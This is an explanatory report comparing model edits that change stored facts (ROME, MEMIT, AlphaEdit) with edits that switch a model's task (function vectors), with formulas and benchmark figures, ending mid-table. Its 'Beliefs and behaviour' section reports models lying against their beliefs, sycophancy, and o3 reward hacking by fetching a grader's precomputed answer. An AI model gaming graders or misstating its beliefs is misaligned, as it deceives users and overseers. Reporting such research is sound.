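# Editing the task a language model performs versus editing the facts it stores

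## What a fact edit and a task edit each change

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour comes from a long and expensive training run, which developers would rather not repeat just to change one thing about a finished model. In model editing, they try to make the change directly inside the model and leave everything else as it was. Much of the research concerns facts, such as updating a model to name the new holder of an office. Another line of research changes which operation the model performs on its input, such as whether it translates a word or gives the word's opposite.

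A fact edit replaces a single stored association, while a task edit changes what the model does with its input. An unedited model continues the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A fact edit might change that answer to "Rome", and a task edit that switches the model from looking up capitals to translating country names into Spanish might change it to "Francia". It is hard to tell from this prompt alone which kind of edit was made, but a prompt about another country should show the difference. Given "The capital of Japan is", the model with the fact edit should still answer "Tokyo", while the model with the task edit should answer "Japón".

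Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The relation in this example works like a function from countries to cities. A fact edit changes that function's output for one input, while a task edit makes the model apply a different function and leaves the original unchanged.

A task can consist of recalling facts, so the difference between a task edit and a fact edit is not the difference between skill and knowledge. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, list "country to capital" among their tasks, next to translation and antonyms. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, switched that task on in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Given "When you think of Netherlands,", the unedited model wrote about tulips and windmills, while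 the edited model wrote "you think of Amsterdam". The edit did not change what the model had stored about the Netherlands.

### The parts of the model that matter here

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a token position. It adds to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe each layer's step as a sum. At token i and layer ℓ,

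$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + \text{attention}_{\ell,i} + \text{feed-forward}_{\ell,i}$$

Here h is the residual stream, and the last two terms are what attention and the feed-forward layer add to it. Attention consists of many heads working side by side (16 per layer in GPT-J, so 448 in all), and each head copies information from earlier token positions into the current one. The feed-forward layer processes one position at a time and sees no others. In "The capital of France is", the model reads its prediction off the final vector at "is", so anything it retrieves while processing "France" has to travel to "is" through attention.

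Weights are numbers fixed by training that stay the same for every prompt. Activations, including the residual stream, are numbers the model computes each time it runs. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from the prompt with no change to its weights. Hendel and colleagues give the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". Since the weights haven't changed, whatever specifies the task of naming colours in that prompt must be in the activations.

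Researchers use activation patching to find which activations carry a given piece of information. They copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run the Colosseum prompt with a single activation, such as the output of one feed-forward layer, replaced by the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where in the model that information is carried.

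The map shows only what differs between the two prompts, so the method works for both facts and tasks. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum finds where the model handles the landmark and recalls its location. Swapping "The Colosseum is in the city of" for "The Colosseum is in the country of" keeps the landmark and finds where the model determines which attribute to retrieve, which is already close to a task. Swapping in an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model represents the language. A claim that "the site of a fact" lies in some layer therefore depends on the pair of prompts used to find it.

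### The target of an edit and its medium

An edit has a target, the fact or task it is meant to change, and a medium, the weights or activations where the editor makes the change. Either target can be edited in either medium. ROME (Meng and colleagues) replaces one fact by applying a computed change to one feed-forward weight matrix. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) replaces a fact without changing any weights. It checks whether a prompt falls within the scope of the edit and, if it does, moves the model's last-layer activation from the region typical of the old fact to the region typical of the new one. For tasks, Todd and colleagues sum the average outputs of a few attention heads into a function vector and add it to the residual stream. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, instead change the weights by adding or subtracting the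 difference that fine-tuning on a task makes to them.

| Target | In the weights | In the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | ROME (Meng and colleagues) | SAKE (Scialanga and colleagues) |
| Task | Weight task vector (Ilharco and colleagues) | Function vector (Todd and colleagues) |

The term "task vector" has two meanings. Ilharco and colleagues coined it for a direction in weight space, with one number for every weight in the model. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused it for a single vector of activations taken from a prompt with examples. This report uses "weight task vector" for the first and "in-context task vector" for the second.

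ROME edits facts by changing weights, while function vectors change the task by adding to activations, so comparing them varies both the target and the medium. If function vectors disturb less of the model's other behaviour, the reason may be that tasks are easier to isolate than facts, or only that an added vector has no effect once one stops adding it. A fair test holds either the target or the medium fixed. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, held the target fixed by running ROME and SAKE, which steers activations, on the same 120 fact edits to GPT-2 XL. The medium made little difference on three measures. Both methods inserted the new fact almost every time, the edits carried over to rewordings in 80% of cases for ROME and 85% for SAKE, and ROME preserved 86% of unrelated answers to SAKE's 83%.

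A steering vector, meaning any vector added to the activations while the model runs, takes little compute and is reversible but acts on every input, as *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out. A weight edit can be made to act only when a particular neuron is active, and SAKE's scope check is meant to give an activation edit the same selectivity. The two kinds of edit are mechanically more alike than these differences suggest, because a feed-forward layer writes its output directly into the residual stream. *CoRect* (2026) therefore treats a change to that layer's weights as a way of injecting a steering vector.

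### Three scores for an edit

Suppose an edit changes France's capital to Rome. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, so "The capital of France is" should now give "Rome". Generalization measures whether the edit also works for other wordings of the prompt, so "The city that serves as France's capital is" should also give "Rome". Specificity measures whether unrelated answers stay the same, so "The capital of Spain is" should still give "Madrid".

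Meng and colleagues score edits by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the new object, o*, and the correct, old one, o^c. Their efficacy score is the share of edits after which o* is more probable than o^c, and their paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts. "Rome" therefore only has to be more probable than "Paris", so even a score of 100% doesn't show that the new object is the model's top choice. For specificity, they chose prompts about other subjects that share the old answer, which are harder than the prompt about Spain. The France example has no such neighbours because no other country has Paris as its capital, but an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris can be tested with prompts about other things in Seattle. The specificity score measures how often the old answer remains more probable than the new one on these neighbourhood prompts.

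None of these scores is very informative on its own. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the new facts, efficacy reached 100% and the paraphrase score reached 96.6%. But the neighbourhood score fell to 10.3%, from 83.0% in the unedited model, because the model had learned to give the new answer to nearly any similar prompt.

That fine-tuning changed only one layer, but whether this makes it "local" depends on the definition. *ALOE* (2026) uses "locality" to mean leaving unrelated behaviour unchanged, while *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) uses it to mean confining the edit to a small subset of parameters. An edit can have the second property without the first. The meaning of "generalization" also varies. In *ALOE* it means that the edit carries over to equivalent wordings of the same request. Scialanga and colleagues also expect answers to related questions to change, so a model edited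 to name a new US president should also change its answer about the president's son.

The same scores apply to task edits, with different prompts. To test efficacy, one gives the model a word on its own, with no examples. Todd and colleagues did this with GPT-J on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given examples. It got 5.5% right without the function vector and 57.5% with it. To test generalization, one puts the word in an ordinary sentence. GPT-J completes 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", and with the English-French vector added it writes "tous les jours".

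Specificity is hard to define for a task edit because the edit is supposed to apply to every input, so there are no neighbouring subjects it should leave unchanged. It should instead preserve the model's other abilities. For example, a model edited to translate country names should still complete "17 + 25 =" with "42". But even this requirement depends on whether the editor wanted the model to translate everything or only when it would otherwise have named a capital.

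### Localized, modular, general

A function vector in GPT-J draws on 10 of the model's 448 attention heads. Results like this suggest that models may store tasks in a tidier form than facts. "Tidier" here refers to three properties, each measured separately.

A representation is localized if a few components are enough to produce the behaviour. Activation patching can test this in two ways, which can give different results. Copying activations from a working run into a broken one tests which components are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from a broken run into a working one tests which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components. If the answer needs both, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either one is enough, restoring one brings the answer back and breaking one does no harm. Real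 models contain backup heads that behave in this second way, so other components may be able to take over from a small sufficient set. Todd and colleagues also found that a function vector loses its effect when they add it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation the later layers carry out. Ten heads may therefore be enough to select translation as the task, but far from enough to perform it.

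A representation is modular if changing it leaves other behaviour intact, which is measured by comparing performance on control tasks before and after the change. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a weight task vector for toxic writing from GPT-2 Large and cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training the model directly away from toxic text cut toxic outputs to zero but raised perplexity above ten billion. Specificity scores also measure modularity, but over a much narrower set of prompts.

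An edit is general if it works on inputs and formats that were not used to make it. Accuracy on these held-out prompts measures how general an edit is. Raw accuracies for fact edits and task edits are not directly comparable, because the held-out prompts for a fact edit all concern one subject and what follows from it, while those for a translation edit can contain any word in the dictionary.

### Beliefs and behaviour

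Comparing fact edits with task edits matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because many unwanted behaviours are things a model does rather than things it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to lie, and a lie as a statement that contradicts that belief. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so, and will also send a traveller bound for the capital to Paris. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A fact edit could correct a false belief, but it would not help with a model that holds a true belief and states something else.

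When a model cheats on a test, it is also hard to name a fact one could edit to stop it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3, asked to write fast code, wrote a program that fetched the answer the grader had already computed. Asked afterwards whether this adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR's running catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had reached 44 cases of AI agents clearly acting against what their users wanted. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, may be similarly hard to correct with a fact edit. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work that traced it to late layers, where the model overrides factual knowledge it has learned.

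Edits aimed at behaviour can change some of this. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered models, chiefly Llama-3.3-70B, along an "honesty" direction in their activations, which significantly raised their scores on MASK. But that direction came from contrasting honest with dishonest replies and is not a function vector. Honesty is a way of answering any question, which is much less specific than a task like "translate this word", so success in steering honesty is only indirect evidence about editing tasks.

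## How to rewrite a stored fact

Most methods for editing facts in the weights find the component that recalls the fact, then compute a change to its weights. This procedure is known as locate-then-edit. ROME established the approach in 2022, and its two best-known successors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, build on its update formula. Meng and colleagues explain ROME with an edit meant to make GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

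### Finding where the model recalls the fact

The first step is causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same prompt. An example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the token vectors themselves, so the model can hardly tell which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
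3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needs to recall the fact.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a gap of about 18.5 points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points on average. Late layers at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, which was expected because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token, several tokens before the answer.

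At the last subject token, restoring the outputs of the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single feed-forward output had almost no effect. The trace therefore identifies a band of middle layers but no single layer where the fact is stored. ROME nevertheless edits only one layer, on the conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

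Another experiment tested whether the feed-forward layers recall the fact. The researchers restored the residual stream at the subject as before, but held the feed-forward outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then no longer helped, but restoring a later one still did, so the feed-forward layers in between must add something the answer depends on. They found no such gap when they held attention fixed in the same way. They propose that the middle feed-forward layers respond to the subject by adding stored information about it, and that attention in higher layers then carries it to the end of the prompt.

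These results are averages, and some facts don't fit the pattern. GPT-2 XL relies on the token for "Mitsubishi" to recall where "Mitsubishi Electric" has its headquarters, and on "Windows" to recall who makes "Windows Media Player". ROME always edits at the last subject token, which in such cases isn't the one that tracing identifies. Tracing doesn't by itself show which layer is best to edit, but when Meng and colleagues tried edits at different layers and tokens, they worked best at the last subject token and generalized best at layer 18, within the band that tracing identified.

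### Treating a layer as a memory

A feed-forward layer contains two weight matrices. In GPT-2 XL, the first expands the 1,600 numbers at a token position into 6,400, and a nonlinear function then determines how active each of them is. In ROME, these 6,400 numbers are the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into 1,600 numbers, the value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory in which the key identifies the subject and the value contains the model's stored information about it. But every key passes through the same weights, so a change made for one subject can alter the output for others.

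To compute the key for the Space Needle, ROME runs the model on text that ends with the name and records the 6,400 numbers at the name's last token. Earlier words affect these numbers slightly, so ROME puts short random texts in front of the name and averages the results. Without these prefixes, ROME's overall score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores) fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

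The new value is harder to find, since nobody knows in advance which 1,600 numbers represent "is in Paris". ROME finds them by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the layer's output at the last subject token until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". No weights change during this search. A second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

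Once it has the key and the value, ROME changes the weights in one step:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

- W is the layer's second matrix before the edit, and W' is the same matrix afterwards.
- k is the subject's key and v the new value, both written as columns.
- Wk is the value the layer returned for this key before the edit, so v − Wk is the change the edit has to make.
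- C is the average of kkᵀ over many keys, which ROME collects by running the model on Wikipedia articles. It records which entries of a key tend to be active together. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The symbol ᵀ turns a column into a row. The denominator is a single number, and dividing by it makes W'k equal v exactly.

The formula solves a constrained least-squares problem: among all matrices that return v for k, find the one that changes the layer's output on ordinary keys as little as possible, measured by the total squared change. If K is the matrix with those ordinary keys as its columns, Lagrange's method gives

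$$(W' - W)\,KK^\top = \Lambda k^\top$$

for some unknown column Λ. KKᵀ is C up to a scale factor, which cancels out in the end. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives W' − W = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and the requirement that W'k = v then fixes Λ. Meng and colleagues start from a stronger assumption, that training had already made W the best least-squares fit to its old keys and values, but the formula doesn't need it.

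The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name. For any input key, the edit can shift the output only along the direction v − Wk, and the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how far.

### A worked example of leakage

The effect on other keys is easier to see with two numbers per key than with 6,400. Suppose W is the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the key k = (1, 0) return v = (0, 1), and C has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), and C⁻¹k divided by the denominator is (1, −0.5), so the update is

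$$W' - W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | none |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 1) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| (0.9, 0.44) | (0.9, 0.44) | (0.22, 1.12) | (−0.68, 0.68) |

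The edit was meant to change only the first row, so the shifts in the last two rows are leakage. The shift is larger for the key more similar to (1, 0).

The key (0.5, 1) also overlaps with (1, 0), but C keeps its output from changing. The 0.5 off the diagonal of C means that a key with 1 in second place typically has about 0.5 in first place. The update shifts a key's output in proportion to how far its first entry exceeds this expected amount. For (0.6, 0.8) the expected first entry is 0.4, which leaves an excess of 0.2. For (0.9, 0.44) it is 0.22, which leaves 0.68. If C were the identity matrix, the shift would depend on the whole first entry, and the outputs for the three keys would shift by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 times (−1, 1). So C reduces leakage, but leakage still grows with the overlap between a key and the edited one.

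The greatest overlap is between prompts about the same subject. GPT-2 XL reads from left to right, so the key it computes at "Needle" doesn't depend on the words that follow, and is identical in "The Space Needle opened in" and "The Space Needle is in downtown". *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes the key in these methods as encoding the subject, and the value as encoding the relation and the answer. The weight update therefore applies the new value in full to questions about the tower's age as well as its location. Whether the model still gives the right opening date depends on how much the optimized value changes besides the location.

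Editing a stored fact can introduce other errors. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". Meng and colleagues call this kind of error essence drift.

### How ROME scored in 2022

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 records. Each record specifies a false answer to insert, such as Paris for the Space Needle's location. The false answer starts out less likely than the true one, so an editor can't get credit for an answer the model already favoured. Each record also has two rewordings of the prompt and ten neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects that share the old answer. The researchers chose these subjects because they expected the subjects' keys to lie close to the edited key, where the worked example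 shows the most leakage.

They compared ROME with five other editors on 7,500 of these records, making each edit to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. Two were forms of fine-tuning, one of which capped how far any weight could move. Knowledge Neurons changes the weights of a few neurons that seem responsible for the fact. KE and MEND each train a second network to predict the weight change.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
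|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only editor tested whose edits carried over to rewordings of the fact without damaging facts about similar subjects. On GPT-J it scored 99.9 out of 100 on the edited statement, 99.1 on rewordings and 78.9 on facts about similar subjects. Fifteen volunteers compared text from edited models. They were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as capped fine-tuning's as the more consistent with the new fact, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

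The older benchmark, zsRE, consists of questions with true answers, and a model gets credit only if its top prediction is correct. ROME reached 99.8% efficacy on it. But a good specificity score on zsRE is weak evidence that an edit was precise, because the test uses a randomly chosen fact, whose key is unlikely to resemble the edited one. Fine-tuning cut the neighbourhood score on CounterFact almost in half, yet it scored 23.2 for specificity on zsRE, against 24.2 for both ROME and the unedited model.

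Because of its design, ROME changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. If it edits the Space Needle's location, the fact "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit, because its subject is Seattle and so it has a different key. Other facts that follow from the new one may also stay unchanged.

### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

Applying ROME repeatedly to the same model soon breaks it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found that ROME worked well on GPT-J for about 10 facts and deteriorated from 32 onwards. After 10,000 facts, its efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were all about 50%, no better than choosing at random between the old answer and the new one.

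Their own method, MEMIT, inserts all the facts in one calculation. It stacks the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the values they should return in a matrix M₁. It then looks for the weights with the smallest total squared error over the old and new associations together, which gives the update

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

R contains the change required for each new key. C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by λ, typically 15,000. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as its representative locate-then-edit method and describes λ as setting the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones.

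ROME makes the edited key return exactly v, whereas MEMIT allows some error on the new facts to disturb the old ones less. For a single fact in a single layer, MEMIT's update reduces to ROME's multiplied by a/(1 + a), where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the worked example, with C₀ equal to C, that factor is 4/7. The key (1, 0) then returns about (0.43, 0.57), a little over halfway to its target, and all the leakage is also multiplied by 4/7. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in practice. With only a few edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity.

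MEMIT also spreads each change over all the layers identified by causal tracing, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first optimizes the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 8 until the model gives the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. Each edit changes the input to later layers, so MEMIT recomputes the activations after every step.

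After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 on paraphrases and 73.7 on neighbours. The unedited model scored 83.5 on neighbours. The edits took about seven and a half hours. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, MEMIT scored 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 on the same measures.

An editor first has to estimate C for each layer, which can take longer than the editing. MEMIT's original set-up processes about 44 million tokens per layer, or some 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that less than 0.3% of those tokens is enough. The formula needs an invertible matrix, which takes roughly as many independent keys as a key has entries (16,384 in GPT-J). In the paper's tests on GPT-J, using twice as many keys as entries gave almost the same results as the full calculation, while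 Llama 2 7B needed about ten times as many.

MEMIT added its 10,000 facts all at once. Someone who maintains a model will more often add facts as they come up, which is harder. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test in which MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time. ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, but MEMIT's neighbourhood score still fell steadily as the edits accumulated.

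### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

MEMIT weighs old facts against new ones, so with enough new facts the old ones give way. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove this trade-off. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and work out which directions in the space of keys these facts leave unused, known as the null space. They then build a matrix P that strips from any key the part lying along the directions in use. For a preserved key k₀, nothing is left, so Pk₀ = 0. If the edit adds ΔP to the weights, then

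$$(W + \Delta P)\,k_0 = Wk_0$$

and the layer returns for k₀ exactly what it did before, however large Δ is. The complete update is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where R and K₁ have the same meaning as in MEMIT, Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits don't undo them, and I is the identity matrix. MEMIT's C₀ has dropped out because the projection takes over its job.

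If (0.5, 1) is the only key to preserve in the worked example, every permitted update has rows proportional to (1, −0.5). The update computed earlier has this form, so it leaves the output for (0.5, 1) unchanged, but it still changes the output for (0.6, 0.8), which is not protected. Protecting (0.6, 0.8) as well would leave no unused direction in the two-dimensional space, so no edit would be possible. A real model has thousands of dimensions, but few directions are completely unused. AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01, so it preserves the outputs for protected keys only approximately.

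Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits, in successive batches of 100, to Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 for efficacy and 94.2 on paraphrases, against 65.7 and 64.7 for MEMIT. On GPT-J the two methods were nearly level on both measures, but AlphaEdit scored higher on neighbouring facts, at 75.5 against 63.6. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3's performance on six general language tasks held up through 3,000 edits, whereas with the other methods it was close to zero by 2,000. But AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score on Llama 3 fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9 after the 2,000 edits. The guarantee covers the sampled keys, and a neighbouring fact's key can lie partly outside the directions they span.

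### How AlphaEdit has fared since

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the 2,000-edit experiments with the original code and got nearly the same efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the efficacy they measured on CounterFact.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
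| GPT-J | 15.70 | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.80 | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.10 | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.20 | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models did no better than a coin toss. Strangely, GPT-J had recovered by 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

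The method also doesn't work well on every model. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 99.8 on Qwen2.5 3B but only 45.3 on Gemma 2 2B and 48.9 on Phi-3 3.8B. The method assumes that a change to W reaches the residual stream unchanged, but Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the stream. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is why the method did poorly on Gemma 2. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because that model preferred the false answer 46% of the time even before editing, so the test set-up may have been faulty.

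The edited models often generated incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits, when their probability-based scores looked excellent. Part of the problem was probably a fault in the code that generates text. Working around it appeared to fix the unedited models, but the edited ones remained incoherent, and the study did not establish whether the software or the edits caused the remaining incoherence. Anyone who edits a model this way should read its output as well as check its scores.

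A stricter test lowers AlphaEdit's specificity much further. Park and colleagues used only CounterFact facts that the model answered correctly before editing, and required the model to generate the right answer, not just rank it above one alternative. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit still had 97.3% efficacy but preserved only 31.0% of neighbouring answers. When they made the same edits one at a time, it preserved 16.5%.

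They trace much of this leakage to overlap between keys. Part of every key is common to many subjects and may reflect only that the subject is a proper noun. An edit that acts on this part affects all of those subjects. On neighbourhood prompts, the common part accounted for 81% of the effect of AlphaEdit's update, measured by squared size. Their method, SUIT, removes the common part from the key before computing the update and restricts the new value to two directions, one for the old answer and one for the new. SUIT reduced the common part's share to 2% and preserved 74.2% of neighbouring answers, with 99.7% efficacy.

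AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT may also owe less to the projection than the original comparison suggested. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods with 2,000 edits each and gave all of them AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits. With it, MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B, and AlphaEdit for 95.6%. On Qwen2.5 7B the figures were 93.4% and 86.0%. This comparison covers only efficacy, not the effect on neighbours, where AlphaEdit had its advantage on GPT-J. High efficacy was also weaker evidence of a successful edit than it seemed, since on CounterFact all nine methods usually gave the new answer even when the prompt contained "is not".

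## How to switch the task a model performs

A prompt with a few examples of a task can switch a model to that task. In 2023, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues each found that activations recorded while a model reads such a prompt can also switch it to the task. When they inserted these activations into a run on a prompt without examples, the model performed the task.

### Extracting a function vector

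Todd and colleagues first gave GPT-J many prompts with examples of antonyms, averaged the residual stream at the last token, and added this average at layer 12 while the model read a new word without any examples. GPT-J then gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. But the residual stream at that point contains everything the lower layers have added, most of which may be unrelated to antonyms. To isolate the task, they looked for the attention heads that carry it from the examples to the last token.

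The first step is to build the prompts. Each task had 100 prompts, each with ten example pairs followed by a query, which is a new word for the model to answer. In an antonym prompt, one pair might be "Q: hot" and "A: cold", and the prompt ends with a query and an empty "A:". Only prompts that the model answered correctly were used.

Next, they average what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token:

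$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here a with the subscripts ℓ and j is the output of head j in layer ℓ, t is the task and Pₜ is the set of prompts for it. The query varies from prompt to prompt, so the average should mostly retain what the prompts share, which includes the question-and-answer format as well as the task.

They then make 25 prompts per task with shuffled labels, in which each input is paired with a random answer, so that "hot" might go with "slow". The model can still see what kind of word the answers are, but not how they relate to the inputs. While it reads such a prompt, the researchers replace the output of a single head with that head's average from the correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer, y:

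$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect, p̃ is the shuffled prompt and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives to y after reading it. Suppose the query is "increase" and the model gives "decrease" a probability of 0.10. If replacing one head's output raises this to 0.35, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.25. Averaging over all shuffled prompts and then over all tasks gives the average indirect effect:

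$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{Tn}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_{t,i})$$

Here T is the number of tasks, n is the number of shuffled prompts per task, and p̃ₜᵢ is the i-th shuffled prompt for task t.

The method resembles causal tracing, but it replaces an activation with an average over other prompts instead of restoring one from the same prompt, so the replacement can't contain the answer to this query. It also takes many more runs, about 200,000 to score GPT-J's 448 heads on 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts per task.

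The heads with the highest scores form the set A. In GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about ten heads, so Todd and colleagues kept ten. They used 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% in each case. GPT-J's ten heads are mostly in its early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs on one task:

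$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

The scores are averaged over tasks, so the same ten heads supply the vector for every task, and only their outputs differ. To switch the task, one adds vₜ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

### What the accuracy figures count

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses, and plurals. The table gives average accuracy (%) for a query on its own (zero-shot) and for a query that follows ten shuffled examples.

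| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled | Shuffled with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
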